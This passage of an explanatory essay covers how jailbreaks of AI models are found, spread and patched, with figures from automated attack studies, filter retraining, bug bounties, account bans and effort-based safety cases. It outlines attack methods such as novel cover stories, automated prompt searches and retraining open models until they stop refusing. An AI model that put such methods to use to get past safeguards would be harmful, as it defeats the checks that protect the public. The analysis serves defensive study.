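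A jailbreak can also spread from one model to another. In CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, Matt Fredrikson discusses jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that also worked on leading commercial ones. Fredrikson co-founded Gray Swan, the security firm that runs some of the tests described earlier. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so an attacker can practise on a private copy without risking a ban. However, in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI says that attacks developed with full access to an open model now transfer less well because companies' training methods have diverged.

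Small open models can also write the attacks. In *AutoRAN*, Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a small open model that rarely refused anything, and attacked OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with it. With up to ten attempts per request, it got harmful answers to at least 88% of the requests in each of three test sets, as judged by GPT-4o. Those targets are now old, and weaker attackers did much worse against Gemini 4 Argon in the tests by Kurakin and colleagues.

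### How quickly a defence goes out of date

Piet and colleagues also measured how a filter's performance changed as new jailbreaks appeared. They trained it on the first month of their 2023 data and did not update it. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

Weekly retraining prevented most of this decline. Over the whole period, it cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, with the filter set to flag one harmless prompt in 1,000. After the first month, the retraining used the filter's own labels for new prompts, and the filter did as well as one retrained every week on correct labels. This worked because most of the jailbreaks changed gradually. If a completely new kind had appeared, the filter could have labelled it harmless and then been trained on that error.

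Piet and colleagues therefore built a second detector that tests what a suspicious prompt does. It combines the prompt with ten requests that a model would normally refuse, and counts how many kinds of harmful answer result. It missed 4.1% of jailbreaks but caught some unfamiliar ones that the first filter had missed. Throughout the study, the researchers assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the filter, so their figures show how fast jailbreaks drifted in 2023, not how fast an attacker can respond to a patch.

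AutoRAN shows that training can give little protection when the attacker changes style. In that study, researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,000 attacks that used four kinds of cover story. Before the training, every attack in the test succeeded. Afterwards, attacks with the four familiar kinds of story succeeded only 6% to 10% of the time, but attacks with four new kinds still succeeded 86% to 92% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried one familiar story and then one new one would have about a 90% chance of success, with roughly one more attempt than before the training.

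The training-based defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* did no better against attackers who adapted. But larger models with broader training seem to resist new attacks better. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks that OpenAI had kept out of its training, whereas Qwen3-8B resisted about 11% of attacks with new cover stories.

A filter can also learn a lot from very few examples. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) took one successful example of each of several attack methods, had a language model write 1,000 imitations for each method, and retrained a filter on them. Across three target models, the success rate of new attacks of the same types fell by 99.6% on average, and that of modified versions by 93.6%. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

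If a modified attack had originally worked half the time, a 93.6% reduction would leave it working 3.2% of the time. An attacker who could make 22 independent attempts would still have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Peng and colleagues also chose the modifications in advance, while a real attacker would look for one that the new filter missed. Their modified attacks kept much of the original method, which may be why their filter performed so much better against them than the model in AutoRAN did against new stories.

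### From discovery to patch

A patch prevents more harm if it arrives before the jailbreak spreads. Suppose someone uses a new jailbreak once on the first day, and the number of daily uses doubles every day after that. A patch at the end of the fifth day would come after 31 uses, and one at the end of the tenth day after 1,023. But the developer has to notice the jailbreak first. Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could identify harmful answers after sending them. That would be harder if a few people kept the jailbreak secret.

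In June 2026, Anthropic had to patch a leading model, Fable 5, under unusual pressure. After the model's release on 9 June, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. On 12 June, the government barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities, so it suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new filter blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases by 30 June, and users regained access on 1 July.

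The severity of the jailbreak is disputed. Anthropic says the technique gave attackers little new help because several weaker models could find the same software flaws. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the American think tank shortly before access returned, described the question as unresolved. The case also provides little evidence about how far a jailbreak can spread before a patch, because the model was unavailable for most of the time that Anthropic was working on one. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, so it doesn't show how long the filter would hold against people looking for other techniques.

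Tests of successive systems give a rough idea of how long a defence remains effective. The table combines events from CNAS with results from two other sources. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, and SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* describes a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report weaknesses.

| Date | Result |
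|---|---|
| By December 2025 | The institute had broken every system it tested, but for some models the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months |
| January 2026 | 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's latest defences |
| February 2026 | The institute's automated search found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters |
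| April 2026 | The institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours |
| June 2026 | About 100,000 attempts in a public bug bounty found two narrow jailbreaks for Fable 5, while the institute developed one for single-turn conversations within hours |

The table shows that a good result can become out of date within weeks once someone invents a better search, but it doesn't measure a trend, because the systems and testers differ. A developer can respond by improving the design as well as patching individual attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a filter that reads each answer together with its question, which makes a harmful exchange harder to disguise. Human testers found 2.2 times fewer high-risk weaknesses per attempt than with separate filters for questions and answers, though the new filter needed more computing power.

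Bug bounties help developers learn about jailbreaks before criminals use them. In the Fable 5 bounty, an estimated 1,000 hours of work produced two narrow jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute needed only hours to develop its own, so how much a bounty finds evidently depends on who takes part. Developers also need to know which reports are most urgent. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks partly on "discoverability", meaning how easily other people could obtain the technique, and CNAS proposes a similar criterion, "diffusion". On either scale, a jailbreak known to one laboratory would score lower than the same jailbreak posted online.

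Account bans make a long automated search harder. The UK AI Security Institute ran its search on accounts exempt from bans, and says that ordinary accounts would probably have been banned. If Anthropic had blocked half of the 660,000 queries and banned each account after 100 blocks, the search would have used up 3,300 accounts. That would stop most individuals, but Anthropic says that Alibaba had nearly 5,000 accounts in just one of the pools it used to copy Claude's answers. Banning accounts after ten blocks would raise the number needed to 33,000. The institute recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many queries, since a filter that judges each query separately cannot detect a search.

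Stricter filters also block more harmless requests. If one request in 10,000 is hostile and a filter blocks 0.1% of the harmless ones, it blocks about ten harmless requests for every hostile one, even if it catches every attack. Anthropic accepted that its June patch would cause more false alarms during routine coding. Its biology safeguards had a similar problem. In August, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that an update had cut the number of biology queries diverted to a less capable model by about 85%.

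Liang and colleagues found that strict safety instructions cut their attack's success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 96% to 8%, but the share of harmless test requests that the model refused rose from about 10% to 22%. A developer could block every jailbreak by refusing every request, so any claim that a patch works should include how many harmless requests it blocks.

### Copies that nobody can patch

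All these countermeasures depend on the developer controlling access to the model. *Illusory Safety* (2025) points out that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release or effectively restrict access to it. The developer can publish a safer version, but copies people have already downloaded still work, and a user who runs one privately can switch off any separate filter.

Owners of faulty cars and ordinary users of faulty language models both have good reason to accept a software update. Suppose 95% of an open model's users switch to a corrected version, and the 5% who keep the old one include everyone who misuses it. Ordinary mistakes would fall by about 95%, but misuse would not fall at all.

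Misusers of an open model may not need a jailbreak. They can train it further until it stops refusing, and *Illusory Safety* found that models retrained this way complied with most harmful requests. Jailbreaks are also easier to find on open models, which Davies reports were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. An old copy of an open model won't gain the abilities of newer models, so the harm it adds may shrink if its potential victims improve their defences.

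### Could the total still be predictable?

Total harm can be predictable even when attackers act strategically. Card fraudsters choose their targets and change tactics when a bank blocks them, yet banks treat fraud as a routine cost of business. An AI developer might hope that misuse will follow the same pattern, with total harm changing slowly even as individual jailbreaks come and go.

A total like this can be stable if it comes from many small, separate losses, because the random differences between them largely cancel out. Suppose 100,000 fraudsters steal an average of £500 each per year, with a standard deviation of £1,000. If they succeed or fail independently, the total will be within £0.6 million of £50 million in most years.

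Ups and downs in what individual fraudsters steal don't cancel out if they all depend on the same trick. Suppose there are 100,000 thefts a year, averaging £750 when the trick works and £250 when banks have blocked it. The total will then swing between about £75 million and £25 million, and adding more fraudsters won't make the swings smaller relative to the total. A stable total therefore also requires that no single trick accounts for too much of the theft, or that banks improve their countermeasures about as fast as fraudsters improve their tricks.

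Some misuse of AI probably meets these conditions. Many people separately and directly ask for help with small crimes. OpenAI accurately forecast how often GPT-5.4 would help with crime, which suggests that the total for direct misuse can be steady enough to forecast, at least over a few months, though the forecasts cover only one release and two weeks of traffic. Low-value scams may be similarly steady, as long as the scammers use different methods.

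Jailbreaks fit the comparison less well, because thousands of people can use the same prompt until the developer blocks it for all of them. Countermeasures also change. A new model can change what attackers are able to do, and a new filter can force them to use different methods, sometimes within the same month.

Card fraud is also easier to count and limit than harm from AI misuse. A bank can cap how much a customer spends in a day, and the customer will usually notice if money is missing. A developer can limit how often someone uses its model, but not how much harm they do with a single answer. Victims usually don't know that a model was involved, so the developer may never learn of the loss.

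The largest harms are the hardest to forecast from past totals. If an attack that does £5 billion of damage has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is £50 million a year, the same as from the fraudsters in the example. The fraud would appear in the first year's accounts, but ten years of records would have about a 90% chance of containing no such attack.

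## What can be measured when users are adversaries?

A system can run for years without a breach because nobody attacks it. Littlewood and colleagues therefore proposed measuring security against the effort that attackers spend, rather than against time. If *E* is the effort an attacker needs for the next breach, the probability that the system withstands an effort of *e* is

$$R(e) = P(E > e).$$

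If 100 attackers of similar skill each work for ten hours and 20 of them succeed, $R(10\text{ hours})$ is about 80%. The whole curve contains more information than the average time to jailbreak. Suppose every attacker needs about 50 hours to jailbreak one chatbot, while for another, half need one hour and half need 99. Both chatbots take an average of 50 hours, but an attacker with only one evening has a chance only against the second.

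The curve need not fall to zero, because some attacks may fail no matter how much effort goes into them. For example, an assistant that commits to a plan before reading any outside material will ignore many injected instructions, however carefully written.

$R(e)$ describes how well the system resists a given effort. The number of breaches per year also depends on how much effort attackers make, which Littlewood and colleagues treated as a separate question. A developer can investigate $R(e)$ by paying people to attack the system, but the effort real attackers make is up to them and can change suddenly.

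### Why an hour is a poor unit

An attacker's effort includes money, skill and preparation as well as time. Littlewood and colleagues gave the example of a bribe, which takes almost no time but is more likely to work if it is larger. Carmakers face the same difficulty when they rate an attack's feasibility by five separate factors.

Littlewood and Brocklehurst soon joined two Swedish researchers in an experiment to measure effort directly. In *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993), students attacked a network of 22 workstations that other people were using. The researchers wanted 10 to 15 attackers and chose final-year engineering students with a keen interest in computers. They looked for people of similar skill because they did not yet know how to combine skill, time and money into one number. Such an experiment can produce an effort curve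 for these students, but a professional might be much faster.

Recent jailbreak tests give some idea of how much an attacker's skill matters. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations of 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. A program generated 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester chose another 500. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as biological weapons or hacking. Against Grok 4.5, 6% of the random combinations and 77% of the tester's met this standard. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2% of the random combinations and 46% of the tester's did.

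Attackers also benefit from other people's work, which records of their own attacks won't include. This partly explains why an expert needed ten minutes to break one leading system and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the first had a publicly known weakness, while the second required a new jailbreak. If that jailbreak became public, the next attacker might need only minutes.

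Because of automation, an hour of expert work in 2026 can include far more attack attempts than an hour in 2024. A $330 automated search by the UK AI Security Institute matched a result that thousands of hours of human attacks on Anthropic's filters had achieved only once. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the institute's testers sending thousands of automated prompts to a chatbot until it answered a request it had refused.

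Adding up different people's hours is also a problem. If every hour of attack had the same chance of success, the curve would be $R(e) = \exp(-\lambda e)$, where $\lambda$ is the expected number of breaches per hour. A thousand people working for one hour each would then be as dangerous as one person working for 1,000 hours. Littlewood and colleagues doubted this was realistic, and the results of the public bounty for Fable 5 support their doubt. If all hours were equal, the bounty's 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak would imply, with 95% confidence, that finding one takes more than 333 hours on average. Yet the UK AI Security Institute developed one for single-turn conversations in only hours. Skill probably explains part of the difference, but beginners may also spend their first hour on the same obvious ideas, so a thousand of them can try fewer different attacks than their total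 hours suggest.

### Have jailbreaks become harder to find?

The institute's comparison implies that expert effort rose roughly fortyfold within six months. Its more recent results don't show a further rise. In spring 2026, according to The Star, its testers got hacking advice from the newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

However, the seven-hour and six-hour results are not directly comparable. One concerned biological misuse, which developers defend against particularly heavily, and the other hacking. The testers' tools had also improved, so the safeguards could have become stronger even though the times were similar. Davies, who leads the institute's team of testers, says that jailbreaking the latest models takes about 30 minutes for some companies' models and five hours for others, and that some kinds of request take only about ten minutes. The choice of company and subject can therefore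 affect the result as much as the date does. A model's general ability is also a poor guide to its robustness, accounting for only about 10% of the variation in data that the UK AI Security Institute analysed from a public competition.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* offers a closer comparison, because Anthropic tested four successive safeguards in much the same way. Testers tried to get answers to eight dangerous questions. The table counts an attack as a serious weakness if it drew answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The intervals are exact Poisson, as for Waymo's crashes.

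| Safeguard | Attempts | Serious weaknesses | Per million attempts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 (10 to 32) |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32) |
| A cheap filter, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 (2.9 to 21) |
| A check of the model's internal state, then a filter | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28) |

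The rate fell from the first safeguard to the last, but all four intervals overlap. If the first and last were equally hard to break, the last would have done at least this well about 15% of the time. The true uncertainty is greater than the intervals show, because they are calculated as if every attempt were independent, while a tester may send thousands of variations on one idea.

The ranking also depends on the unit of effort. The second and third safeguards have almost the same rate per attempt, but testers needed less time on average to find a serious weakness in the third. Both protected the same model, but Anthropic changed the questions and the bounty terms for the later test. No bounty participant found a jailbreak for the third safeguard that got all eight questions answered, but experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

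Even the number of hours can be uncertain. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) estimates that testers in an earlier bounty worked for 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. It calibrates the estimate with the testers' own reports, which may have exaggerated the time.

Anthropic's newer results are reported in several units. Besides the public bounty for Fable 5, SC Media mentions a private one with 2,000 submissions and a 20-hour test by the company 10a Labs, which tried to create ransomware using an older model behind Fable's safeguards. Neither the private bounty nor the test produced a jailbreak. Nobody can convert the submissions into hours without knowing how long each one took.

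Timm and colleagues tested every model with the same collection of attacks within about two weeks, which made the results easier to compare. They estimated how much an attacker with their toolkit would spend trying random combinations of attacks before finding a universal jailbreak. The estimate was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If one exists for either model, finding it would likely cost more than $14,000, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

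That $14,000 is a lower limit for one method of attack. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that learn from the model's replies, which can work better against strong safeguards. They found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either, although the UK AI Security Institute had found one within six hours. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* also mentions a jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. The automated judge missed about 24% of the successes that people identified, so a combination that actually worked on 80% of requests would probably have scored below the 75% threshold.

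### From testers' hours to expected harm

If a jailbreak takes 40 hours to find, whether the model is safe enough to release depends on how many people would spend that long looking and what they could do afterwards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could work this out.

The developer first collects harmful requests that represent the steps of a dangerous project. Testers try to get useful answers to them, and the developer records how many each tester gets over time. When testers trigger a ban, they keep their accounts so that the experiment isn't interrupted, and the developer adds to their recorded time the time a real attacker would need to get a new account. A second team estimates this delay by trying to evade the identity checks.

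The next step is to estimate the harm. Let *a* be the number of people who attempt the project each year and *D* the average damage if one succeeds. Let $f(t)$ describe how long people are willing to work on it, and $p(t)$ be the chance of success for someone who works for a time *t*. Then

$$\text{expected harm per year} = a\,D\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt.$$

The integral is the average attacker's chance of success. Safeguards reduce it by delaying progress. If a project takes four weeks with an unprotected model and evading the safeguards takes another eight, an attacker reaches the same chance of success after 12 weeks instead of four.

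Suppose 100 people a year attempt such a project. Sixty would persist for four weeks, but only ten would persist for 12. Anyone who finishes has a 5% chance of causing £10 million of damage, and anyone who stops early causes none. If the project takes four weeks with an unprotected model, an average of three people a year would succeed, causing £30 million of damage. If safeguards lengthen it to 12 weeks, an average of one person would succeed every two years, causing £5 million of damage a year. If these people would have caused £2 million a year without any AI, the protected model adds £3 million. The developer compares that figure with the most risk it will accept.

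These figures depend on assumptions about who attacks. Clymer and colleagues consider novices acting alone, with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 each. They assume the testers are more skilled on average, so the test should overstate how quickly novices succeed. The developer has to argue separately that the model adds no serious risk by helping anyone else. That would be difficult for some current models. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

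The model also needs an estimate of how long novices persist. Clymer and colleagues count only attempts that last more than two weeks, and assume that a fixed number start each year and that each succeeds or fails independently. They rely on experts to estimate the distribution of persistence, and an error in that estimate can greatly change the predicted damage. If 30 people in the example persisted for 12 weeks instead of ten, the annual damage would be £15 million rather than £5 million.

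What attackers hope to gain affects the result only indirectly, through the time they are willing to spend. A public jailbreak could make a project quick enough to attract new people, but Clymer and colleagues assume that it would not change the number or timing of attempts. In the example, a public jailbreak that removed the eight-week delay would return the annual damage to £30 million. If it also doubled the number of people who tried, the damage would be £60 million.

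The developer therefore keeps testing after release, buys jailbreaks on black markets if they become cheap enough for a novice, and strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within a month if the estimated risk gets too close to the limit. In one simulation, the risk took three months to exceed the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so responding within a month was soon enough. This approach works when an attacker's project takes weeks or longer. Clymer and colleagues accept that it is hard to apply when an attacker can do great harm quickly or with only a few requests.

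They call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose cautious ones. But a developer that repeatedly overestimates the risk will restrict useful models unnecessarily. The calculation is still helpful because a developer using it must state which numbers its conclusion depends on, so critics can dispute, for example, the number of people who would persist for 12 weeks.

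### A thousand attackers

The number of attackers who succeed can depend heavily on whether they succeed or fail independently. Suppose 1,000 people attack a model, and each has a 10% chance of success before running out of time or money. If they act alone, about 100 will succeed, with the number falling between 81 and 119 about 95% of the time. The chance that nobody succeeds is $0.9^{1000}$, or less than one in $10^{45}$. If the first person to succeed posts the jailbreak before the others give up, and it works for everyone, all 1,000 can use it.

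A developer could improve the safeguards and reduce each attacker's chance. The table shows what this achieves.

| Each attacker's chance | Expected successes if nobody shares | Chance of at least one success | Expected successes if the first is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | Almost 100% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 10 | Over 99.99% | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 63% | 632 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 10% | 95 |

With 1,000 attackers, reducing each one's chance of success from 10% to 1% prevents about 90 successes if they keep their discoveries to themselves. If they share, it prevents almost none, because at least one attacker will almost certainly succeed and the others can then use the same attack. With sharing, the reduction starts to help only when each attacker's chance approaches one in 1,000, because then all of them might fail.

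Attackers can also succeed or fail together without sharing anything. Littlewood and colleagues asked whether different attackers might choose from the same small set of ideas. In the extreme case, if all 1,000 attackers tried the same trick and it had a 10% chance of working, the expected number of successes would still be 100, but the actual number would be either zero or 1,000.

### Do worst-case tests exaggerate the danger?

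Most attackers are less capable than professional testers, and many give up or lose their accounts before they succeed. An expert at the UK AI Security Institute took seven hours to develop an attack, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar one. A developer could reasonably object that expert tests describe a threat that few attackers pose.

Suppose ten of the 1,000 attackers are experts, each with a 60% chance of success, and the other 990 are novices, each with a 0.1% chance. If nobody shares, about seven people will succeed. A developer who applied the experts' success rate to everyone would predict 600, so the objection is correct about this forecast.

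But the chance that at least one of the ten experts succeeds is 99.99%. If that expert publishes a prompt that anyone can paste, the novices no longer need skill. Expert tests therefore exaggerate the danger less when the method is easy to pass on. For example, the institute's automated search was hard to reproduce, but anyone could have used the jailbreaks it found.

Catching attackers helps most when they need many requests. A ban after the 20th request can stop a project that needs 40, but it comes too late if a single answer was enough. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a race in which attackers may give up or get caught before they find a model they can break. Attackers who give up on the strongest model can still try another company's model that is easier to break. The estimated costs of breaking a model range from $58 to more than $14,000. Good safeguards on one model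 still reduce the harm people do with it, but total harm may fall much less unless the weaker models are also less useful to attackers.

A developer needs evidence from a realistic mix of attackers, including those who give up, to forecast annual harm. It also needs to know how soon the best attackers could find a jailbreak, so it can decide how quickly it must be able to respond to one.

### A claim in four parts

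A safety claim for a chatbot could combine a failure rate for ordinary use with a curve showing how often attacks succeed at each level of effort. It would also have to state which attackers it covers and when it stops being valid.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Accidents | In a random sample of a million ordinary conversations, 40 contained a dangerous mistake. The 95% interval is 29 to 54 per million. |
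| Attacks | Twenty professional testers worked separately. Two found a universal jailbreak within five hours, and eight within 40. |
| Attackers | The claim covers up to 1,000 novices a year who work alone for no more than 40 hours each, use ordinary accounts and know only published jailbreaks. |
| Expiry | The claim lasts for three months, or until the model or its safeguards change, a working jailbreak becomes public, or a new method cuts the testers' time by half. |

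From the second row, $R(5\text{ hours})$ is 90% and $R(40\text{ hours})$ is 60%. With only 20 testers, the 95% interval for $R(40\text{ hours})$ runs from 36% to 81%. With 80 testers and the same success rate, it would run from 48% to 71%. Both intervals apply only to testers with similar skills and tools, so they don't account for the possibility that someone will invent a better method. The developer should therefore publish the testers' experience, access to the model and computing budget along with the curve.

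The developer should not combine the first two rows into a single failure rate. Doing so would require knowing how much effort attackers will make next month, and the combined rate could change tenfold without any change to the model. Separate figures also show whom each improvement helps, since a filter that doubles the effort needed for a jailbreak may not make a wrong dosage any less likely.

The expiry condition is necessary because a safety case has to cover more than the decision to release. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise much of the work on AI safety cases for concentrating on that decision. They write that in established safety engineering, the argument begins during development and continues until the system goes out of service. Engineers consider an aircraft safe partly because of how they designed it, as well as because it didn't crash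 in tests. The developer in the example would likewise have to explain why its safeguards should work, as well as report that testers rarely got past them.

A company that builds a product on somebody else's model may not know when its claim has expired. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model's owner can update the model without notice. The company would need a contract that guarantees notice or a fixed version of the model.

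The parts of the claim can become outdated at different times. If someone publishes a working jailbreak, the 40-hour result immediately stops being a guide to what novices can do. Because ordinary users were never looking for a jailbreak, their accident rate remains valid unless the developer's patch changes how the model answers them.
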